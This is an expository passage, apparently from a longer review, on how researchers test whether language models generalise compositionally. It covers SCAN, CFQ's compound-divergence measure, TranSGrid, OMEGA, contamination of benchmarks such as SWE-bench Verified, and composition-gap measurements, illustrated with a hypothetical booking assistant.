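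The "jump" test is arguably unfair, since nothing in training showed the network that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their setup might be too opaque for a computational model. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), avoided this problem by holding out new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump", "around" and "right", and confirmed the original conclusion. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so even passing it might mean little.

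Hupkes and colleagues report that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, generalised better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, a sign that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. Researchers still use SCAN for small controlled experiments. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) varied the share of distinct commands in training from 4 to 80 per cent and again found that models with lower coverage did worse on new compounds. It also found that measuring how much a model's internal representations of different elements interfere with each other could predict which compounds the model would get wrong. Testers with access to a model's internal activity could use this measure to find likely failures.

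COGS, the test of translating sentences into logical formulas, dates from 2020 and applies the same approach to something closer to English. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula has to record who ate what. According to *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026), the test contains words in grammatical roles that they did not have in training, new combinations of familiar structures, and sentences nested more deeply than any in training. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, originally scored 96 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence and only 16 to 35 per cent on the new kinds, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). Wu and colleagues revised COGS and showed that some of that difference came from the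 notation of the formulas.

The SCAN scores are now of historical interest, since they describe small networks whose only training data was fewer than 21,000 short commands. A current language model has trained on a vast number of sentences containing "jump" before it is given SCAN. The SCAN files have also been public for years, so a high score from such a model could partly reflect contamination.

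### Measuring how new a test is

Lake and Baroni chose what to hold out by intuition. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to calculate how demanding a split between training and test data is. In their view, atoms (the individual parts) should be about as frequent in the test set as in the training set, so that a failure cannot come from unfamiliar parts. The frequencies of compounds (combinations of atoms) should differ as much as possible between the two sets.

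Keysers and colleagues compare the training and test sets using the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how much two frequency distributions overlap. The coefficient is the sum of p^α × q^(1−α) over all items, where p is an item's frequency in the training set, q is its frequency in the test set, and α is a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. The divergence is 1 minus the coefficient. They set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

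A tiny example with four atoms shows how this works. Let A be the question frame "Who … Inception?", B the verb "direct", C the frame "Did Christopher Nolan … Goldfinger?" and D the verb "produce":

| Set | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Training | AB: Who directed Inception? | CD: Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger? |
| Test | AD: Who produced Inception? | CB: Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger? |

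Each atom makes up a quarter of the atoms in both sets. The product for each atom is 0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 0.25, and the four products add up to 1, so the atom divergence is 1 − 1 = 0. Each compound makes up half of the compounds in one set and none in the other, so every product is 0 and the compound divergence is 1 − 0 = 1. This split is ideal because every atom in the test set is familiar and every compound is new.

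Setting α to 0.1 matters when some test compounds also occur in training. Suppose the training set has 100 questions, of which 49 are AB, 49 are CD, one is AD and one is CB, and the test set is unchanged. The atoms still match exactly. The compound coefficient is now 2 × 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.68, so the divergence falls from 1 to 0.32. With α at 0.5, it would fall only to 0.86. The lower value makes the measure respond mainly to whether a compound occurs in training at all, which suits the test because a model might memorise a compound from even one example.

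To apply the measure on a larger scale, Keysers and colleagues built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions such as "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?" A model has to translate each one into a query for Freebase, a public database of facts. Software generated every question from a fixed list of rules and recorded which rules it had combined. The rules are the atoms and their combinations are the compounds, so both are known exactly. The calculation gives less weight to compounds that nearly always occur inside the same larger one, to avoid counting them twice.

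Some older kinds of split are less demanding than they look. One of them keeps every query pattern in the test set out of training, but its compound divergence on CFQ is only 0.008 because nearly all the smaller combinations inside the new patterns are familiar. Splitting CFQ by query length gives 0.176. Splits by length can also change the distribution of atoms. On SCAN, holding out long commands gives an atom divergence of 0.106, five times the limit of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues allow, so a failure there could come from the changed mix of words. The splits they built to maximise compound divergence reach about 0.7 on both datasets, with an atom divergence of 0.02 or less.

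All three network architectures tested did worse as compound divergence rose, and the correlation was strong. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same correlation for architectures designed specifically to combine parts. A tester can therefore plot accuracy against divergence instead of relying on one split. If a model's accuracy fell from 95 per cent at a divergence of 0 to 90 per cent at 0.7, its score on an ordinary held-out test would fairly indicate how it handles new combinations. If accuracy fell to 20 per cent, the ordinary score would mostly reflect performance on familiar ones.

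### A network trained on many small languages

In 2023, Lake and Baroni published a method in *Nature* called meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. If a network can learn to be systematic, as they suggested children might, practice on many small languages could teach it to do so.

As Goodale and Mascarenhas describe the method, each training item is one long string containing a few examples from an invented language and a question. The examples might show that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue disc and "kiki" a green disc, and that "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" three blue ones. The network has to work out what "kiki blicket" means. Every language has four words for colours and three for operations on them. In the test languages, one colour word appears only on its own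 in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN. The network's weights do not change when it is given a new language, so it has to infer the rules from the examples in its input, much as a chat assistant does when a user shows it a few samples. Lake and Baroni reported that one version was perfectly systematic on their test, while GPT-4 reached 58 per cent.

Their test used only a handful of complex questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the same examples, generated 100 random questions, and ran each with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the questions correctly under all assignments and 25 under none. On the other 24 its success depended on which word stood for which colour, although that should make no difference.

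One question they studied closely has the form "red surround yellow after yellow thrice". "Surround" places the first colour on both sides of the second, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "after" puts whatever follows it first. The correct answer is three yellow discs, then red, yellow, red. The network answered questions of this form correctly in 46 per cent of cases. Another 24 per cent of its answers fitted an unintended grouping of the words, and almost all the rest fitted no grouping. Accuracy was 62 per cent when green was the colour seen only on its own and 16 per cent when it was yellow. But the network succeeded on an almost identical question in which all three colour words were the same.

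Lake privately suggested to them that they shuffle the examples, in case the particular order they had used was causing the failures. Shuffling raised the share of correct answers to 64 per cent, and to 41 per cent for yellow. The original order therefore explains some of the failures, but a systematic learner should not be sensitive to order.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the operation "thrice" so that it repeated a colour some other number of times. In Lake and Baroni's training languages, every operation produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though less reliably as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. It failed outside the range even when the answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without any operations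 that produced four discs, the new version could not reliably handle those operations, although it had been trained on both shorter and longer ones.

One could excuse the network's failure at length nine as a lack of evidence, because the training languages gave it no reason to expect an operation that long. The gap at length four is harder to excuse, and so are the 25 questions that the network never got right, because they used words and operations from languages of exactly the kind it had trained on. Lake and Baroni tested people on their original questions, but nobody has yet tested people on the new ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not make the same mistakes. That seems very likely for filling in a missing length of four between three and five, but less obvious for the longer random questions, since people also lose track of nested instructions.

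### When the steps interact and nobody lists them

Unlike many real requests, a SCAN command already says what to do and in what order, so the network only has to carry it out. The command's parts also barely affect each other, since "twice" means the same whatever the verb. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, built a task called TranSGrid to find out how much easier these two features make a test.

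A TranSGrid problem shows two six-by-six boards filled with digits. The model has to find a sequence of moves that turns the first board into the second. There are ten types of move, which shift a row or column around by one place, swap neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a two-by-two block of cells. This gives 86 different moves when each place a type can apply is counted separately. A program executes the model's answer, and any sequence that produces the second board counts as correct.

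Because moves overlap, a short series of them can mostly cancel out. In the following example, all the moves rotate a two-by-two block within the same six cells:

| Move | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 | 5 6 7 |
| Rotate the left block clockwise | 5 1 3 | 6 2 7 |
| Rotate the right block clockwise | 5 2 1 | 6 7 3 |
| Rotate the left block anticlockwise | 2 7 1 | 5 6 3 |
| Rotate the right block anticlockwise | 2 1 3 | 5 7 6 |

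The four moves swap 1 with 2 and 6 with 7, and leave the rest of the board unchanged. A model that sees only the first and last boards has to work out that four rotations produced these two swaps. Qi and colleagues defined twelve such patterns, each three to five moves long, and built test problems containing zero to three of them.

They trained seven Transformers, with between 0.96 million and 88 million adjustable numbers, on 30 million problems that needed one to nine moves. An ordinary held-out test contained 4,800 new problems from the same generator, and the TranSGrid test contained 4,800 problems with a controlled number of patterns. Both included lengths of up to twelve moves. These are the largest model's results, first when it gives one answer and then when any of its eight best candidates may be correct:

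| Test | One answer | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out test | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid, all problems | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid, 1 to 4 moves | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| TranSGrid, 5 to 8 moves | 54.3% | 65.2% |
| TranSGrid, 9 to 12 moves | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Variant in which moves do not overlap | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Variant that supplies all moves but the last | 65.3% | 78.4% |

The 15.8 per cent on the longest problems partly reflects their length, because three of the four lengths in that group exceed anything in training. The middle group avoids this complication because its problems are all within the training range, yet the model fails nearly half of them. Qi and colleagues also compared the two tests at equal lengths and found a substantial gap at lengths up to nine, so productivity cannot explain the whole difference.

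The two variants restore the features of SCAN. In one, the moves act on separate parts of the board, so they cannot cancel each other. Qi and colleagues changed only problems of up to nine moves. The largest model's score returned almost to the level of the ordinary test. Qi and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in learning how moves interact, which they call the inductive part of the task. But the change also makes the moves easier to identify from the final board, since each one leaves a visible trace, so the variant can't separate the difficulty of learning the interactions from that of inferring hidden moves.

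The other variant gives the model every correct move except the last and asks it to finish. This removes most of what Qi and colleagues call abduction, which here means inferring the steps from the desired result. They report that the score again returns roughly to the level of the ordinary test. That is true when the best of eight answers is counted (78.4 against 80.2 per cent), but eight tries at one missing move is a generous allowance. With a single answer, the model scores only 65.3 against 79.6 per cent. This lower score suggests that the model often loses track of the board even when it is given the moves, so part of the fall comes from difficulty in following a long sequence rather than in finding it.

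This implies that a high score on older tests such as SCAN and COGS shows a model can carry out new instructions, but is weak evidence that it can find the right steps itself or handle steps that change each other's effects. Ana's request requires both, because she states a goal and the converted time determines the price. The results don't mean the older tests are easy, however. Neither variant holds out a whole family of compounds, as SCAN did with "jump", and recurrent networks failed that test almost completely even though the command listed every step.

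### Training a language model on known families of problems

The networks described so far each learned a single artificial task. Sun, Hu and colleagues (*OMEGA*, 2025) applied a controlled split to a general language model and to mathematics at the level of a demanding school competition. They wrote 40 templates, each of which can generate any number of problems of one kind and compute the answers. In one template, for example, the problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and in another it is to count the routes through a grid with blocked squares. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time and tested three kinds of generalisation.

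In the exploratory tests, the model trained on the two easiest levels of a problem family and then attempted a harder one. The gains were often large but uneven. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30 per cent and rose by 61 points at the training levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training levels but by only 8 points on harder problems. On greatest common divisors, training on levels one and two raised accuracy at level three from 6 to 10 per cent, but training on levels one to four left accuracy at level five unchanged at 3 per cent.

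The compositional tests combined two skills that the model had trained on separately. In one case, the model trained on finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and on finding the roots of polynomials, and the test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Training produced no improvement on this combination. In most of the other settings, accuracy on the combined problems rose by about six points or less, although accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69 per cent. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, and they shrank substantially when Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in the pair with a related one.

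Two of the checks for a competence gap apply here. First, the model did not master all the separate skills. Its accuracy on one of them, a pattern-matching problem, rose only from 6 to 22 per cent, so even a model that combined its skills perfectly would fail most problems that depended on that one. Second, the combined problems may require more than the two trained atoms. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that one cannot solve by applying the skills in turn. Finding a common divisor of polynomials requires noticing that factors of a polynomial behave like factors of a number, which may count as a third atom. In CFQ, one can settle such questions by checking the list of rules, but nobody has a comparable list for mathematics.

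The transformative tests required a different method from the one the model had practised. In training, the model counted the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which can be done by working through the cases. The test asked for the number of words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. Working through cases is impractical for a general n, but only three of the 3ⁿ strings of that length are impossible, those that repeat a single letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. Accuracy on problems like this stayed near zero in most settings. In one family, which asked for the rank of a matrix, accuracy on the unconventional problems fell from 70 to 40 per cent after training, while accuracy on the conventional ones rose by 56 points.

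Sun and colleagues also tested four stronger models, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, without training them. Accuracy was near 100 per cent at the easiest levels and fell towards zero as the problems grew more complex. At the hardest level of one family, dozens of attempts per problem produced no correct answers, although a standard method needs to track only 36 intermediate states. In about 38 per cent of its wrong answers at the easiest level, DeepSeek-R1 had reached the right answer in its working text and then changed it. Because the four models' training histories are undisclosed, this part of OMEGA tests difficulty and does not provide a controlled split between training and test problems. All four models date from early 2025, so their scores don't show what models of late 2026 can do.

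### From small networks to a deployed model

Someone evaluating a deployed model can't assume it will fail at these rates. The largest TranSGrid network is much smaller than a commercial language model, and size affected the result. The gap between the ordinary test and TranSGrid was 39 points for the network with 11 million adjustable numbers and 24 points for the one with 88 million. Results from seven small models aren't enough to determine whether the gap would close in a much larger network or settle at some lower level. A deployed model can also write out the board after each move or run a program to check its answer, whereas these networks had to produce the moves directly.

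Using a pretrained model, as in OMEGA, deals with the problem of size but gives up some control over what the model was trained on. Qwen2.5's pretraining data may well have included greatest common divisors of polynomials. The experiment therefore shows how little this round of reinforcement learning transferred to the combined problems, but not that those problems were new to the model.

Compound divergence has a similar limit. Calculating it requires knowing how often every compound appears in the training set, and outsiders don't have the training sets of most deployed models. Publishing the data would not be enough, because ordinary text does not come with a list of the rules that generated it. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an atom and then find every combination of atoms in trillions of words.

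A deployed model could also have a hidden gap, a competence gap that its usual benchmark scores don't reveal. Ana's company might suspect one in its assistant, but it can't retrain the model with every hour-dependent price left out, so it needs some other reason to believe that a request is new to the model.

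## Deciding what is new to a model whose training data are undisclosed

For most deployed models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a given combination occurred in training. To argue that a request is new, a tester has to rely on indirect evidence, such as its date, how many people have had access to it, or how rarely its parts appear in public text.

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a system's skill at a task reveals little about how well it generalises, because a designer can give it almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. We can infer a general ability to learn from a person's skill at chess, since nobody is born knowing the game, but we can't make the same inference about a chess program. Chollet therefore wanted tests to control for a system's priors (the knowledge it starts with) and its experience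 (the data it has learned from). He based ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, on an explicit list of priors that he intended to be close to those of humans.

Chollet also said that none of this matters when the task as specified is the whole purpose of the system, because skill at the task is then the right thing to measure. Ana's company would not care whether its assistant had memorised every booking pattern in the logs if next year's requests were certain to follow the same patterns, but they won't, so it has to care.

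### Evidence of contamination

The most thorough public audit of contamination in a leading benchmark concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue report and the code as it stood before the repair, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two findings that are easy to confuse.

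OpenAI found evidence that models had trained on some of the problems. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each one. GPT-5 could vary its approach over 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much specific detail the answers contained. For certain problems, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text. Given only one problem's identification number, Gemini produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames, along with the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used a second judge to check the strongest cases and reviewed the published examples by hand. The evidence of exposure is convincing, but OpenAI gives no figure for how many problems the models had trained on or how many points this added to their scores.

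OpenAI also found that many of the tests were faulty. Its engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not, such as the name of a new function. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model had trouble with, so these are not error rates for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the 500, though some of the other 362 may also be faulty.

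Faulty tests lower a model's score and exposure during training raises it, so each can hide the other's effect. Exposure can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2's working text mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter of that name. A capable programmer without this knowledge would probably have failed the problem.

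OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the same probing had turned up fewer and milder cases. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the Pro tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70 per cent, so models must be passing some of them. This is partly because some of the tests are too lax. A model might also guess an unstated requirement or remember it, and the score does not show which.

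Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search tool that covers 45.6 terabytes of text, and reports that 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks had more than trivial overlap with three large text collections. Measuring how much overlap has raised a score requires a fresh version of the same test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison between GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k, a new, uncontaminated set. Some models did better on the old set, by up to 8 per cent. This is enough to change a ranking, but it doesn't suggest that the models had only memorised answers.

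Some researchers look for memorisation in a model's behaviour instead. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to benchmark items, of a kind that a person would ignore, and scored how suddenly the answers of eight open code models got worse. They expected memorised answers to get worse more suddenly than understood ones. StarCoder was among the most sensitive models, scoring up to 0.8 on the APPS benchmark, which was part of its training data. Scores were low on two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of leaking into training data, below 0.1 on CVEFixes and 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign of real generalisation. That may be right, but a model that does equally badly on the original and the changed item would also get a low score. They also point out that a high score can mean the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

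### Tests that a model is unlikely to have met

The simplest safeguard is to use test items written after the model's training cut-off, the date of the newest material in its training data. The model cannot have trained on text that did not yet exist. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding new problems for this reason.

Using test material newer than a model's training data stops being a safeguard when developers release newer models. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) trained models to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, starting from the Qwen2.5 family because it plausibly predated the conference's 2025 decisions. It also compared its system with GPT-5.5, whose December 2025 cut-off fell after those decisions became public, so it tested GPT-5.5's memory directly. GPT-5.5 recognised many of the papers, but the decisions it claimed to recall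 were no better than chance once its bias towards "accept" was taken into account. It was also equally accurate on papers it recognised and papers it did not. This check is useful for any test whose material is no longer newer than the model's training data, though a model may hold information that such questions fail to bring out.

Using a training cutoff date also means trusting the developer, and the date can show only that an item's wording is new. If Ana types a booking request this morning, no model has trained on that sentence, but thousands of older requests may have the same structure.

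Private test items can be new to a model whatever its training cutoff. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks with privately written tasks, and Yu and colleagues published only 10 of the 101 skills and 10 of the 100 topics in Skill-Mix. Privacy weakens with use, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the items to the company that runs it. Privacy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI could have at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems it audited because the problems and tests were available, but users of a secret test cannot check it this way and have to trust its owner.

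A program can generate new test items on demand. A booking template with four whole numbers, each between 1 and 1,000, has a trillion versions, too many for a model to memorize the answers. A high score on random versions is good evidence that the model has a procedure for the template. It is evidence about new compounds only if the generator also varies the arrangement of the steps, as Qi and colleagues' generator did with its overlapping moves. Developers can write generators too, so the model may already have trained on a similar template through reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems.

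A model cannot recall facts about invented content, because no earlier text explains what "dax" or "blicket" means in a language that a tester made up last week. However, the language may be a familiar task with new labels. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 experiment in which worked examples raised models' accuracy in Pyth, an obscure programming language related to Python, from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent. They attribute the gain to the models' familiarity with Python.

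They wanted languages without such a bridge and chose five existing ones that programmers invented largely as curiosities. Programs in Whitespace consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and those in Shakespeare read like dialogue from a play. Their 80 problems range from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. The best of the five models they tested solved all 80 in Python. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the documentation for each language in their instructions. The table compares the number of public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with the best result by any model under any of five prompting methods:

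| Language | Public projects | Most problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 |

Sharma and Chopra attribute the steep fall mainly to the models' lack of training data, but they acknowledge that the languages are also difficult by design. Each language can express any algorithm in principle, but that doesn't make them all equally easy to write. Among the five, rarity is a poor predictor of performance, since the models did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer public projects than Brainfuck. Separating rarity from difficulty would require a language that is rare but no harder to use than Python. The basic setup also told models to output only code, although some methods let them see error messages and try again up to five times. The result therefore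 shows a large failure under those conditions, and only part of it can safely be attributed to newness.

### Arguing from the number of combinations

Skill-Mix relies on the huge number of possible combinations to argue for newness, so it doesn't have to show that a particular request is new. Yu and colleagues tried to strengthen this argument by choosing topics whose names make up about one word in a million in a large collection of books. They also found that 17 of their 101 skills were rather common in web text. Leaving these out made the test much harder for most models, which suggests that the models' success depended partly on how often they had encountered each skill.

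Several open models derived from LLaMA-2 ranked far above it on a popular leaderboard in 2023 but did worse than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat when the test required them to combine skills. Yu and colleagues call this "cramming for the leaderboard". They suspected that training aimed at the leaderboard had harmed the models' general language ability.

The method supports a claim only about the proportion of answers that are new. Even if at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers were new, the tester doesn't know which ones. The training data of some open models are also undisclosed. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* used a mixture of web pages and code as a substitute for the pretraining data of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, which their developers did not release. A calculation based on chance will also underestimate how often skills that naturally occur together, such as metaphor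 and exaggeration, appear in the same text.

### Models whose training text anyone can search

A few developers publish their models' training data. The best-known example is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can count how often a word or phrase occurs in its training text instead of guessing. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), for example, counts how many of OLMo 3's training documents contain each member of a related pair, such as a country and its capital. It also tests how well a simple linear formula reproduces the way the model gets from the first member to the second. The formula worked better for relations whose second members were common in the training text (a correlation of 0.57), but the frequency of the first members made no clear difference (0.14).

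Such counts are facts about the training text, but they measure compounds only roughly. A document counts as containing a pair if both words appear anywhere in it, even if it never connects them. For example, a travel guide might mention Toronto, Lisbon, time zones and room prices without including a price that depends on converting a time from one zone to another.

Researchers can also trace a model's answer back to training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches trillions of tokens of training text for the longest word-for-word matches with a model's output, then ranks the documents that contain them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test of how well the system finds the source of code whose variables have been renamed. It did better than a rival method on snippets of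 seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it fell behind by 29.7 to 45.3 points on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks the match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many unrelated documents.

An exact match therefore proves that a passage was in the training text, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. A search for Ana's request would probably find nothing, even if the training text contained the same problem about a dentist's appointment in Chicago.

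A more ambitious method is to mix artificial tasks into real pretraining text and train a model on the result, which lets researchers control what is new to it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes doing this with 210 billion tokens of OLMo's pretraining text. In one task, each of a set of tokens has a hidden value from 0 to 99, and the model has to learn which of two tokens has the larger value. To choose a realistic frequency for such tasks, the researchers searched the text for similar natural ones, such as completing "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number, and treated the counts as lower bounds. However, they studied a model they had trained themselves, and its gaps may differ from those of Ana's assistant.

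### Newness as a matter of degree

So far, "new" has meant absent from training. But models are also often worse at things that are present but rare in training, even when the procedure is the same as for common ones. A shift cipher, for example, moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, "hello" becomes "uryyb". With a shift of 12, it becomes "tqxxa". Decoding takes the same steps in both cases, so a program would do equally well on both.

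In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) traced many failures of language models to their original training in predicting the next word. The models' accuracy depended on how common the task was and how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was improbable.

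In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1, which reasons in working text before answering. The model did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

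The effect of task rarity was harder to detect. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions, partly because it was close to perfect on both. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden messages were less probable, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. Its reasoning also used far more tokens when it formed acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it was almost as accurate (99.9 against 100 per cent). A test on which a model scores near 100 per cent can therefore fail to show a frequency effect that appears when the task is harder.

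These results are two years old, and the percentages should not be applied to today's models. They also describe o1 without tools. McCoy and colleagues suggest that running code might remove the effect. A deployed model could write a three-line decoder, which would work as well for other shifts as for a shift of 13. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that automatically generated instructions improved accuracy most on the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. It is debatable whether supplying that rule is fair elicitation, since the rule is part of the solution.

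Frequency effects also occur in more ordinary language. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when rare words replace common ones in the same construction. On one type of passive sentence, the average accuracy of six models asked for a yes-or-no judgement fell from 91.4 per cent with common words to 76.2 per cent with the rarest. For sentences about causing something to happen, it fell from 93.1 to 83.9 per cent. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, accuracy on this second type hardly changed (73.8 against 74.1 per cent). The two methods are not perfectly comparable, because the second covered seven models rather than six, but the results suggest that some of the apparent loss of grammar came from the way the question was put. Some rare words also fit a construction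 badly, which makes the correct answer less certain.

### Telling transfer from recall

Similarity to the training text does not make a test result defective. People who learned long division from a textbook get credit for dividing numbers that the book never mentions. It matters whether the model has learned a procedure that it can apply elsewhere or only the answers to particular cases.

Experiments with known training data show that procedures can transfer. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added mathematical reasoning problems to the pretraining of a small OLMo-2 model. The model then solved easy problems almost perfectly and got 40 per cent right when the solution took five or six steps, while the standard version's accuracy fell quickly as the problems got harder. It could also solve problems more complex than any it had trained on, and in one example it found the shortest solution to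 an 11-step problem. This is productivity in the sense used here, although a 40 per cent success rate is far from mastery.

With a commercial model, testers have to judge what is new to it from patterns in its answers. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and reasoning models on 160 problems that required inferring a likely explanation. People averaged 82.5 per cent on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong. The researchers argue that a model which had memorised the problems would have scored almost perfectly, so the shared difficulty suggests reasoning. The result is decent evidence against wholesale memorisation but weaker evidence of reasoning, because unusual wording or an unfamiliar situation could cause both people and models to make mistakes.

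Stronger evidence would come from cases where transfer and recall would produce different results. A model that is recalling answers should do better on items it recognises than on equally hard items it does not. Konan and colleagues made this comparison. The model may also produce details that nobody could work out from the question, as GPT-5.2 did with "edit_only". If it is applying a procedure, its accuracy should depend on the number and difficulty of the steps and much less on how common the names and numbers are. No single comparison is conclusive, since models can learn a procedure and still apply it less reliably to rare inputs.

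Ana's company could run such a comparison with a few dozen requests. Each would include a room price that depends on a converted hour, but half would involve Toronto and half Kathmandu, which is 4 hours and 45 minutes ahead of Lisbon in summer. Similar scores on both halves would suggest that the assistant has a procedure that does not depend on familiar cities. A lower score for Kathmandu would be ambiguous, because that conversion is harder. The company would also have to test the conversion alone to find out whether the assistant fails at the combination or at one of its parts.

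## Solving the parts but not the whole

Several research teams have tested the parts of a task separately from the whole, as Ana's company would have to do with its Kathmandu bookings. They were looking for a composition gap, where a model solves each part of a task separately but fails the whole task.

### The gap and the baseline of ordinary slips

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked models of the GPT-3 family questions that join two facts, such as who won the golf Masters in the year Justin Bieber was born, and also asked for each fact separately. They defined the gap as the share of joined questions that a model got wrong among those for which it knew both facts. The gap was about 40 per cent, and it did not shrink as the models grew, because larger models improved faster at recalling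 single facts than at joining them. It narrowed when the models wrote out their reasoning. Researchers still use the measure, though the models tested are no longer in use.

Even a model with no difficulty in combining things will show some gap on this measure, because small error rates on the parts add up. With five independent steps at 95 per cent each, the assistant would complete the whole task only 77 per cent of the time. Testing each step once beforehand doesn't change this, because a step that succeeded in the test can still fail in the full request. The model's gap on Press's measure would be 23 per cent, all from ordinary slips. Only a gap larger than such slips would produce suggests trouble with combining. GPT-3's 40 per cent gap on two-fact questions is larger, since slips alone would produce it only if the model got each fact wrong more than one time in five, even among facts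 it had just stated correctly.

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined pairs of grade-school maths problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. They compared each model's score on the pairs with the product of its scores on the first and second problems given separately. A model that scores 90 per cent on both should solve 81 per cent of the pairs. Most models scored below this baseline, and the gap was larger for small, cheap and maths-specialised models. Hosseini and colleagues attributed the gap to distraction by the extra text and weak reasoning on the second problem, not to test problems leaking into the training data.

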